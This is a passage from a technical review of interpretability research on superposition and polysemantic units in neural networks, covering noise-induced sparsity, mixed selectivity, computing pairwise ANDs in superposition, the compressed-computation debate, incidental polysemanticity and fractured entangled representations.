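A unit well below its threshold blocks almost all the noise, while one well above it passes nearly all the noise on, so noise favours units that are silent by default. Noise shifts a unit's average output most when its input is at the threshold, which favours units whose input is clearly negative or clearly positive. The expected loss also contains products of the errors in different units. Units with similar weights receive similar noise, so their errors can add up, whereas units that respond to different parts of the input receive largely independent noise. Bricken and colleagues describe the three effects as pressure towards sparsity, a wide margin around the threshold, and specialised weights.

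A unit still has to be active when the reconstruction depends on it, so the network does best with units that stay inactive for most inputs and respond strongly to a distinctive pattern. As the noise increased, the trained units developed more negative biases and fewer of them were active at once. At a noise level of 0.8, many units trained on pixels responded to short edges or to small spots with a contrasting surround, much like cells early in the visual system. When Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise, the network mostly remained sparse, and its reconstructions were no worse than those of a network trained without noise.

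A similar effect appeared in a small three-block transformer trained to predict text. Training included noise before the ReLU-like layers for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million steps. The table gives the results for a noise level of 3, measured long after the noise had stopped.

| | Without noise | With early noise |
|---|---|---|
| Units active, first block | 17% | 6% |
| Units active, second block | 18% | 2% |
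| Units active, third block | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy on new text | 43.7% | 44.0% |

The effect depends on the network and how it is trained. On the 256-number summaries, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate or large batches found a solution to the noisy task in which half the units were active. On pixels, it also found a sparse solution, which had a lower loss. AlexNet, an image classifier, lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images after noisy training. In AlexNet and some other deep networks, the apparent sparsity came mainly from dead units that never responded.

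The evidence for specialisation is less direct than the evidence for sparsity, and sparse activity alone does not show that units are selective. Bricken and colleagues judged specialisation mainly by looking at the units' weights, and standard measures of weight similarity did not capture the difference they saw. They suggested that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity but did not test this.

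Dropout and input noise favour different codes because duplicating a unit protects against dropout but not against input noise. Dropout removes each copy independently, so with two copies and 10% dropout, the chance of losing both is 1%. Noise in the input reaches every copy through the same weights, so averaging the copies leaves the noise unchanged. The network has to filter it out, which it can do with units that activate only for a strong, specific signal.

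The two pressures are compatible if a layer has enough units, because several copies of a specialised unit can filter input noise and survive dropout. In a narrow layer, spreading each feature over several units leaves fewer units free to respond to only one feature.

### Mixed selectivity and linear readouts

Neurons with "mixed selectivity" respond to several aspects of a task. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. They argued that nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout perform many more tasks.

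Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1, and that a readout has to detect whether exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can do this. Adding a neuron that responds to the product ab makes it possible, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A neuron that responds to a + b wouldn't help, because the readout can already calculate that sum. Of the 16 ways to label the four combinations of a and b with 0 or 1, a linear readout can produce 14 from a and b alone, and all 16 if it also has ab.

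Mixing has this benefit even without noise, and it can also make a code more reliable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) considers stimuli with K attributes, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each combination of values of any O attributes has its own neuron. An order-1 code might have a neuron for red and another for square, while an order-2 code would have one for red squares.

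When the total squared activity is the same, the squared distance between the two most similar response patterns is proportional to O/K, so higher-order codes tolerate more noise in the neurons. The table below shows approximate error rates from Johnston and colleagues' formula for three attributes with ten values each. These rates are for the best possible readout and for activity whose overall size is nine times the standard deviation of the noise in one neuron.

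| Order, O | Neurons needed | Neurons active at once | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 1 in 310 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |

Reliability requires many more neurons. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes could still be best when they counted a fixed amount of energy for each neuron, provided that enough total energy was available. The highest-order code is also at a disadvantage when some errors are worse than others. Its response patterns are all equally far apart, so an error is as likely to be decoded as a completely different stimulus as a similar one. Input noise that can turn a value into a very different one can also cause more errors in some mixed codes than in the order-1 code.

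These results favour mixed selectivity, but they are a poor argument for superposition. A neuron for red squares mixes colour and shape, but it is selective for their combination. The order-3 code has a dedicated neuron for every possible stimulus, so it gains reliability by using more neurons instead of sharing a few. Johnston and colleagues also point out that rotating the axes of a code leaves the distances between its patterns unchanged. A selective code and a rotated, polysemantic version of it are therefore equally reliable when every neuron has independent Gaussian noise of equal size.

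### When mixing makes stimuli harder to separate

Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, studied neurons that respond to several objects at once. In many experiments, the response to two objects together resembles a weighted average of the responses to each alone. Orhan and Ma found that some forms of this mixing severely reduce how accurately a readout can recover the individual objects. This loss was usually greater than that from a large increase in noise, and it grew with the number of objects.

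Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose that they respond to the values s₁ and s₂ of two stimuli as follows, with independent noise of variance σ² in each neuron:

z₁ = (1 − b)s₁ + bs₂, z₂ = bs₁ + (1 − b)s₂

A linear readout can undo the mixing by subtracting part of one response from the other, but this reduces the signal and adds the noise from both neurons. The variance of the resulting estimate of s₁ is

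σ² · ((1 − b)² + b²) / (1 − 2b)²

| Weight of the other stimulus, b | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | σ² |
| 0.1 | 1.3σ² |
| 0.25 | 2.5σ² |
| 0.4 | 13σ² |
| 0.5 | No recovery possible |

Mixing causes this loss because it makes the two stimuli's directions more alike. A 45-degree rotation also makes both neurons respond to both stimuli, but it keeps the directions at right angles and the variance at σ². Orhan and Ma similarly found that mixing did less harm when different neurons mixed the stimuli in different ways.

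The same calculation applies to features in superposition. If two features have directions of length 1 with inner product c, and no other feature is present, separating them linearly multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − c²). The variance rises by 1% at c = 0.1 and more than fivefold at c = 0.9. Noise in the units therefore adds little to the disadvantage of superposition when only a few features are present and their directions are nearly at right angles.

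### Which results apply to artificial networks

Most trained artificial networks give nearly the same output each time they process the same input. Nonlinear mixing still helps linear readouts in these networks, because that benefit does not depend on noise. The reliability benefits that Johnston and colleagues describe apply only where the hardware is noisy or imprecise.

Noise during training can still affect the trained network, as the transformer experiment showed. Dropout may likewise leave a network with redundant units that it no longer needs once dropout is switched off. Whether that redundancy is an optimum or an artefact depends on the objective. It may be the best code for the training loss, which includes dropout. If only performance after training counts, the redundancy is an artefact as long as a network without it does at least as well on new data. Shi and colleagues note that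 noise can also preserve polysemantic units that arose by chance from the initial weights.

A network can sometimes avoid the effects of training noise without changing how it assigns features to units. When Bricken and colleagues added noise only before the second or third layer of a network, the preceding layers grew very large weights and biases, which made the activity so large that the noise hardly mattered. Brains cannot scale up their activity indefinitely because they have limited energy for spikes. Artificial networks have no such energy limit, so a result that assumes fixed total activity applies to them only if something else limits the size of their activations. Dropout is harder to avoid because it sets a unit to zero however large its value. A network also cannot avoid input noise by growing larger weights, because they amplify the noise along with the signal.

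## Whether units that compute gain from being shared

The argument for overlap so far has mostly concerned layers that store features and pass them on. But polysemantic units are usually found in layers where a ReLU or similar function acts on each unit separately. These units compute new features from old ones, and a code that stores features well may be useless for computing with them.

### Why storing does not settle computing

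The smallest storage example put two nonnegative features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, and its readout relied on h taking both signs. If the unit itself has a ReLU, its output is ReLU(f₁ − f₂). This is zero whenever f₂ is present alone, so the second feature is lost.

Sharing also creates a new kind of error. A unit that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of two on/off features, because it is active only when both are on. Connecting x₃ and x₄ to the same unit adds their AND, but the unit is now also active for mixed pairs such as x₁ and x₃, and its output is the same whichever pair is on. Sharing can work only if each result can be identified from the combined outputs of several units with different connections.

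Even if a feature can be read, a network may not be able to compute with it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a linear readout with a threshold can sometimes detect each of two features even though no further ReLU layer makes their AND detectable in the same way. This can happen when the gap between the readout's values for "present" and "absent" is arbitrarily small, so they require the readout to be within a fixed error ε of the correct value.

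Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its input features. A network with dedicated units needs two per feature, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). When features were sparse, the trained network shared units between features. In one arrangement, a unit needed for one output also excited an unrelated output, and a second unit inhibited the unrelated output on the same inputs. Excess inhibition caused no error, because a final ReLU set negative outputs to zero. The squared units of Scherlis and colleagues also perform computation, but they all contribute to a single number, so their results don't have to be separated later.

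### All pairwise ANDs from random wiring

Hänni and colleagues asked how many units a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of d on/off features when at most k features are on at once. A layer with a separate unit for each pair would need d(d − 1)/2 units, or about 50 million for 10,000 features.

The construction connects each unit to each input with a small probability q, gives each connection a weight of 1, and gives each unit a bias of −1. A unit is active whenever at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of the units connected to both.

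Suppose that q = 0.05 and that three features are on. The expected averages are as follows.

| Features that are on | Correct AND of i and j | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| i, j and one other | 1 | 1.05 |
| i and two others | 0 | 0.10 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.007 |

With 40,000 units, about 100 connect to any given pair of features, which is usually enough for the average to fall on the correct side of ½. There are 1,250 times as many ANDs as units, and each unit is extremely polysemantic, connecting to about 500 of the 10,000 features.

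The theorem gives a stronger guarantee. For any fixed k and ε, and for large enough d, some single-layer network makes every pairwise AND readable to within ε on every input with at most k active features. A width of order (log d)⁸/ε² is enough if each feature has its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, small errors from reading them add up in each unit, and the sufficient width rises to order √d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

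These widths are far below d² only for very large d. With 1,000 features, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 100 million, while one dedicated unit per pair would take only 499,500 units. With a million features, Shi and colleagues put (log₂ d)⁸ at about 25 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs. The example suggests that smaller widths may suffice, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

Errors accumulate when such layers are stacked, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a network whose width is of the order of d^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then imitate a logic circuit of width d for many steps on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

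None of this shows that training finds such weights. The closest result is that, before any training, a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases already makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout adds the outputs of units whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. The two groups respond equally on average and cancel when only one feature is on, but the first group responds more strongly when both are on.

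Hänni and colleagues take this result as a hint that real networks may implement something similar. But it also weakens one kind of evidence for that claim, because a probe that detects an AND in a trained layer may be detecting one that random weights would have provided anyway. The result means that units left polysemantic by random initialisation, as the artefact explanation proposes, can still be useful to later layers.

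### The difference between storing outputs and computing them

The theorem about pairwise ANDs fixes the functions in advance. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) instead considers a single architecture that must compute any ordered list of d′ pairwise ANDs, with weights chosen for each list. Its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

Storing which of the d′ outputs are on takes only about log d′ dimensions if few are on at once. A counting argument shows that computing them takes far more. There are at least d′! ways to order the outputs, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is of the order of d′ log d′. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds only of the order of m² bits, so m must be at least of the order of √(d′ log d′).

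For a million outputs, log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A single matrix of 8-bit weights needs about 1,500 units to hold that many bits, compared with a million dedicated units. Sharing can therefore save many units, but far fewer than the logarithm for storage suggests. The bound also applies to networks that get a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs wrong, provided that fraction is below half.

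Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly reaches the bound. It computes any such list exactly with on the order of √d′ log d′ units in a fixed number of layers, as long as at most two inputs are on. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network assigns each output a random set of units. It sends both of the output's inputs to every unit in the set, so the whole set becomes active only when both inputs are on. Overlap between sets causes weak false signals, which the network removes by averaging and applying thresholds. Inputs that affect many outputs need a different scheme. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor on the order of k2ᵏ log d, so the construction is practical only for very sparse features.

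Sharing reduces the number of units here, but not necessarily the amount of information in the weights. A dedicated unit for each AND could be stored as a list of its two inputs, which takes about 2 log₂ d bits per output, the same order as the lower bound for any network. Dedicated units would therefore be competitive if memory for weights were the scarce resource and sparse connections could be stored efficiently.

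Hänni and colleagues can compute about d²/2 ANDs with far fewer units than this lower bound would allow because the bound is for an architecture that must handle every possible list. They compute one fixed collection and leave the choice of ANDs to the readouts, whose weights they do not count. A trained network also computes one particular set of functions, so the lower bound need not apply to it.

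Similarly, a narrow layer can be wide enough for reading ANDs but not for computing them. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the width at which threshold units can read every pairwise AND from features stored along random directions. This width is between 2 and 16 times k ln d when k is small relative to d, depending on how one counts errors and sets the thresholds. Each AND still has its own threshold unit, so the result limits the width of the stored vector and does not show that the units that compute ANDs can be shared.

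Some evidence suggests that training produces shared circuits. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas by gradient descent and found the output-specific sets of units in the signs of the learned weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a one-layer network on the task of computing all pairwise ANDs and reported dense circuits, unlike the sparse random wiring in the theory. Neither result shows when training produces shared units rather than dedicated ones.

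### Fifty units and a hundred functions

Three successive studies, all co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim, examined that question on a simpler task. The first, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), trained a network with 50 ReLU units on 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. The target for each feature xᵢ was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random embedding gave each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carried the inputs past the units to the output and supplied the xᵢ term, so the 50 units had to compute 100 ReLU functions.

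The obvious solution without sharing dedicates one unit to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this solution. It treated all the features about equally, but its outputs were too small. An input of 1 produced about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

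Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly at right angles, and their inner products are typically about 0.03. The residual connection therefore adds a little of every other feature to each output, and the units can lower the loss by cancelling some of it. Training the original network is equivalent to training the 50 units alone on the target

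y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of these small overlaps with their signs reversed.

This form allows the mixing term to be removed, and with M = 0 the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. In the baseline, an ignored feature is positive half the time it is present, and its mean square is then ⅓, so it contributes ⅙ to the loss. Averaging over served and ignored features gives a loss of 0.0833 relative to the probability that a feature is present. Random matrices M also produced a gain, which grew as the size of their entries rose to about 0.03 and then shrank.

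Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether the mixing term merely helped training find a good shared solution. They trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on the clean target. Its loss immediately went to the baseline level, so the mixing had not led it to a shared solution that was also better on the clean task. The units' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions most closely associated with M. A solution built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars.

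*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Its network had the same 50 units and 100 features, each present with probability 0.02, and the clean target ReLU(xᵢ). Under squared error, the network again computed the function for half the features and ignored the rest. When trained instead to minimise the average fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

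The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how unevenly the error is spread across features. It is 1 if half the features have no error and the others all have the same error. The networks trained with squared error had a value of 0.999. Those trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 had values between 0.028 and 0.046, and the results barely varied across ten random starts.

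The fourth-power network gave each feature a code of 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the units in its code averaged 0.34, while those to other units averaged −0.02. To check that the network used these codes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim transferred the activity caused by one feature to the units in another feature's code. In every pair tested, the second feature's output was then the largest.

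Handling only half the features gave a fourth-power loss about 28 times the trained network's. The choice of code mattered little. A hand-designed code with 5 units per feature, small overlaps and only three weight values had a loss about 12% above the trained network's, while unoptimised codes of the same length were 67% to 90% above it.

### Why the exponent changes the best solution

A short calculation explains most of this result. Suppose one feature is present with value 1, and a shared code outputs the same value s for it whichever feature it is. The network also outputs small false values, or leaks, for the other 99 features. Because all the outputs are weighted sums of only 50 units, the leaks cannot all be negligible. A bound in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) implies that with d features and m units, the squared leaks add up to at least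 s²(d/m − 1) on average, which is s² for 100 features and 50 units.

The squared error is therefore at least (1 − s)² + s², which is never below ½. Serving half the features and ignoring the rest also gives an average error of ½, because the error is 0 for a served feature and 1 for an ignored one. Sharing can match this error but cannot improve on it. For example, two features match it when they share a unit that contributes half its activity to each of their outputs.

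A higher exponent makes many small leaks much less costly than one large error. If the leaks are spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the loss with exponent r is

(1 − s)ʳ + 99(s/√99)ʳ

Choosing the best s for each exponent gives the following losses.

| Exponent, r | Serving half the features | Lowest possible loss with equal treatment | Output for the present feature, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
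| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

Sharing has a clear advantage even at an exponent of 2.5, as in the experiments. The predicted output of 0.82 is close to the average slope of 0.81 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured. Reducing every output is worthwhile because it also reduces the leaks. The predicted advantage at r = 4 is about 89-fold, much larger than the measured 28-fold. Perfectly even leaks may not be achievable, and the training inputs contained an average of two features, which interfere with each other.

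When only one feature is present, the calculation gives the same squared error for sharing units as for serving half the features. This explains why sharing brought no substantial gain, but not why training consistently produced networks that serve half the features. That outcome may depend on inputs with several features or on the training process.

Whether sharing units is optimal for this task therefore depends on the loss function, even with the same features, sparsity and number of units. The form of the output also matters. Elhage and colleagues' network shared units under squared error, but its final ReLU could remove negative leaks, whereas the networks in this dispute had linear outputs, which pass every leak on.

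Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks with 50 to 400 units each. They calculated how many features could be present before a weighted sum with a threshold would fail to detect at least one of them on some input. With two features per unit, networks trained with fourth-power error could handle about 4 features at 50 units and 10 at 400. Networks trained with squared error could handle at most one at either width. The difference between the losses persisted with four features per unit.

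Random, untrained codes could handle about 3 features with 50 units and 8 with 400. Most of the fourth-power networks' advantage on this measure therefore comes simply from spreading features over many units, and training the code adds a smaller improvement.

None of these compressed-computation experiments used cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually minimise. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token. It penalises errors differently from either power, so the experiments do not establish which solution is best for a language model's computing units.

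## How training produces polysemantic units without need

Two features can end up sharing a unit even in a layer with enough units to give each feature its own. This happens if the random starting weights favour the same unit for both features and training then strengthens both connections.

### An autoencoder with spare units

*Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder. It has at least as many units as features and no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total activity of the units. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢₖ is its weight on unit k, the loss is

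Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

where j runs over every feature except i. Up to constant factors, gradient descent changes each direction at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

The three terms act as separate forces:

- Feature benefit lengthens a direction until its length is 1.
- Interference pushes a direction away from others that it partly matches. Only positive overlaps matter, because the ReLU sets negative ones to zero.
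- The penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, however large or small the weight is.

### How each feature ends up on one unit

At the start, each feature has small random weights on all m units. Interference is weak because random directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles. Without it, the size of each weight changes at the rate

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²)(|wᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ / (1 − |wᵢ|²)

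Weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink, so the rich get richer. The length of the direction soon settles to a nearly steady value, at which θ is approximately

Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

The threshold is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45, the threshold is about 0.59, so only the largest weight grows. As the others shrink towards zero, the threshold rises, until only one weight remains, close to 1 or −1.

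The number of surviving weights per feature falls roughly as 1/(λt)², reaching one after a time of order 1/λ. A smaller penalty λ therefore delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. The last surviving weight usually belongs to the unit with the largest initial weight for the feature. Each feature ends up on a single unit, but two features can end up on the same one.

### Benign and malign collisions

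Two features collide when they have their largest weights on the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, the features' directions have a positive inner product and the collision is malign. Interference then shrinks each weight at a relative rate equal to the square of the other weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the larger shrinks at a rate of 0.36 and the smaller at 0.64. The smaller weight usually drops to zero, and another unit comes to represent its feature.

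If the weights have opposite signs, the inner product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference, so the collision is benign and nothing pushes the features apart. One feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, as in the earlier examples with two features in one dimension. A third feature would have the same sign as one of them, so at most two features can share a unit.

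The expected number of shared units follows from counting pairs. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has the same favourite unit with probability 1/m, and half of these collisions are benign. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore

d(d − 1)/2 · 1/m · ½ ≈ d²/(4m)

The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/m, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate. The formula gives these values for the range tested:

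| Units, m | Expected polysemantic units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 512 | 32 | 6.3% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

As in the birthday problem, collisions occur even when there is ample room to avoid them. With eight times as many units as features, about 16 of the 256 features still share a unit. The expected number of shared units falls below one only when m exceeds d²/4, or about 16,000 units for 256 features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar width in a proof about training sparse autoencoders. It shows that if the number of units is at least the square of the number of features, the random initial weights almost certainly include a separate, strongly aligned unit for each feature.

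The same formula implies that this mechanism can make at most about a quarter of the units polysemantic, and in this model no unit gets more than two features. Real networks appear to have far more mixing. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to describe GPT-2's 307,000 neurons with short explanations written by GPT-4, which captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Some of the remaining neurons may respond to a single feature that is hard to describe, but pairwise collisions are unlikely to explain the rest.

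Chance collisions should also differ between networks with different starting weights. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two separately trained language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, share patterns of interference between unrelated features. Random starting weights alone would rarely produce this match, so something the models have in common, such as the statistics of text, probably influences which features interfere.

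### Whether features that occur together would separate

A commenter on the forum post for *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result depends on training data in which no input contains two features, so sharing a unit never causes an error. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features occurred independently, and probably vanish if they were common enough and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also agreed that varying how often features co-occur would be a useful test.

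A two-feature calculation suggests when each side would be right. Suppose two features share a unit with opposite signs, and each is independently present with probability p and has value 1 when present. Giving them separate units would reduce the expected squared error by 2p². To reach that solution gradually, one feature's direction has to rotate from the shared unit towards an empty one.

If δ is the feature's weight on the new unit, the expected squared error falls by 2p²δ², but the penalty initially rises by about λpδ because the feature now activates two units. For small δ, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the shared solution is a local minimum.

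With λ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the loss falls below its starting value once δ exceeds about 0.05. Random variation between training batches could plausibly push δ past that value. With p = 0.001, the loss stays above its starting value until δ is about 0.98, so gradient descent would probably leave the features together. The commenter's prediction is therefore plausible for common features, but very rare ones could remain together. Co-occurrence might also prevent some collisions earlier in training, when each feature still has weights on many units.

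A pair that stays stuck is a clear training artefact, because separate units would give a lower loss, but the excess error is only 0.000002 per input at p = 0.001.

### An artefact or one of many optima

In the original experiments, shared and selective solutions have exactly the same loss. A benign collision is therefore both an efficiency optimum and a training artefact, as in the tied two-feature case described at the start.

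Training has to do little to produce this result, because almost all optimal solutions contain shared units. Each unit has two places for a feature, one positive and one negative, and an optimal solution puts every feature in a different place. With 2,048 units, there are 4,096 places for the 256 features. In a random arrangement of this kind, two given features share a unit with probability 1/4,095, so the expected number of shared units is again about 8. Only about 1 in 5,000 arrangements has no shared units.

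Training in this model therefore produces about as many shared units as choosing an optimum at random would. It favours neither sharing nor the rare solutions in which every unit is selective. The result is an artefact, though that word could wrongly suggest that training failed to reach a better solution.

The tie breaks if features sometimes occur together or if additional features become useful. Noise can also change which solution is best. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using theory and experiments, that noise in the units can cause incidental polysemanticity, as can regularisation. In the autoencoder above, noise can replace the penalty in distinguishing the units only if it has a suitable distribution. Independent Gaussian noise of equal size in every unit is unsuitable because it affects a code and its rotations equally. Noise that randomly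 adds σ to each unit or subtracts it does distinguish them, because the noise in the readout of a feature of length 1 never exceeds σ if the feature lies on one unit, but can reach 2σ if the feature is spread equally over four.

In this autoencoder, noise of that kind would also make sharing units better than using selective ones. Suppose that only feature i is present. If feature j has its own unit, noise in that unit sometimes makes j's output positive when it should be zero, which adds σ²/2 to the expected squared error. If j shares i's unit with the opposite sign, j's readout is close to −1 before the ReLU, so the ReLU removes the noise unless the noise is larger than 1. Sharing therefore reduces the error as long as features rarely occur together. A negative bias on the outputs could also suppress noise when units are selective, but this autoencoder has no biases.

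It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger networks. Few modern networks use an activity penalty, and their privileged bases usually come from other things, such as the nonlinearity. It is also unclear whether one can distinguish incidental from necessary polysemanticity using the trained weights alone. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity, which would help show how much of the sharing in real networks is avoidable. Because incidental sharing depends on the course of training, changing the initial weights might remove it without changing the architecture.

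### Overlap in a layer with no privileged basis

The commenter also asked why the model needed an activity penalty, since benign collisions would cause no error without one. The reply was that the penalty gives the layer a privileged basis. Without a privileged basis, units respond to several features because nothing aligns the features with individual units, as in the earlier rotation example.

Rotation and benign collisions produce different kinds of polysemantic units. In a randomly rotated layer of 2,048 units, a feature of length 1 typically has a weight of about 0.02 on every unit. After a benign collision, two features have weights close to 1 and −1 on the same unit. Another rotation can make the rotated layer's units selective if its features are at right angles, but no rotation can separate two features that lie along the same line.

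Even without a penalty, training can leave unnecessary overlap between feature directions. The loss pushes positive inner products towards zero but doesn't affect negative ones, because the ReLU already removes their interference. About half of the inner products are negative at the start of training, and in 2,048 dimensions their typical size is only about 0.02. This superposition is very weak, but it can arise even when there are enough dimensions for every feature to be at right angles to the others.

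### When training stops at an inferior arrangement

The solutions in the penalised autoencoder were equally good, but training can also stop at a solution that is clearly worse than another. Chen, Lau and colleagues examined this in the basic autoencoder with six features and two dimensions. As described earlier, a pentagon that leaves out one feature has a higher loss in this model than a hexagon that represents all six.

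They compared gradient descent with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights given the training data. A region of good solutions has a high total probability if its loss is low or if many nearby sets of weights perform about equally well. For n training examples, the negative logarithm of a region's total probability is approximately

nL + c log n

plus a constant, where L is its loss and c measures its complexity. The pentagon has c = 7 and the hexagon 8.5. The pentagon is less complex because the omitted feature's two weights and bias can vary within some range without changing the loss. Representing that feature fixes all three, and each fixed parameter adds ½ to c.

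The pentagon is more probable when there are few examples, because its lower complexity outweighs its higher loss. As the number of examples grows, the loss matters more and the hexagon becomes more probable. The theory predicted this change at about 600 examples, and in samples from the Bayesian distribution it occurred between 600 and 700.

Under gradient descent, the networks moved from four-sided arrangements to the pentagon, and then to a version of the pentagon in which the omitted feature's bias supplied its average value. This version has a loss of 0.062, 28% higher than the hexagon's. Chen, Lau and colleagues did not observe a step from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian distribution to favour the hexagon. They suggest that the step may occur with low probability.

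These runs don't show how often ordinary training gets stuck, because some began close to a four-sided arrangement, chosen to make transitions easier to observe, and others began from samples of the Bayesian distribution for only 100 examples. They do show that training may not readily move to a better solution even when one exists. Here the worse solution also represents fewer features, so a failure of training can leave a network with less superposition than the optimum, as well as more.

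### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise more broadly that conventional training tends to produce disorganised representations, which split a single concept across separate mechanisms and mix concepts that should be independent. They call this a fractured entangled representation. The opposite, a unified factored representation, encodes each regularity once and keeps independent factors separate.

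Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they found interesting. Each picture came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of every pixel from its coordinates and distance from the centre. Each hidden unit in the network also has a value at every pixel, so one can display its activity as a picture too.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a nearly symmetrical skull and converted it to a standard layered form with the same output. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. The two outputs looked the same, but the hidden activity was very different. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had irregular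 patterns in its hidden layers, and symmetry appeared only at the output layer.

They also varied individual weights. Changing some weights in the evolved network altered the skull in recognisable ways, for example by opening its mouth, whereas changing the trained network's weights distorted the picture. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but released the full set and described the examples as broadly representative.

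The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues examined principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. This makes it less likely that the trained network's features were well organised but didn't line up with its units. Disorganised representations also appeared in networks that used only ReLUs.

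This comparison comes unusually close to the test for a training artefact, because it shows a better-organised solution with nearly identical output in the same architecture. However, the solutions are equally good only if the objective is to reproduce the picture. Picbreeder's users repeatedly chose which variants to breed from, and this favoured networks in which small changes produced interesting pictures. The networks trained by gradient descent were fitted to a single fixed target, without that selection pressure.

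This evidence is also only indirectly relevant to superposition. Entanglement in these networks means features affect one another when they should vary independently, and Kumar and colleagues did not count sparse features or measure whether units responded to several of them. The evolved skull therefore shows that gradient descent can miss an orderly solution, but not that polysemantic units in language models are unnecessary.

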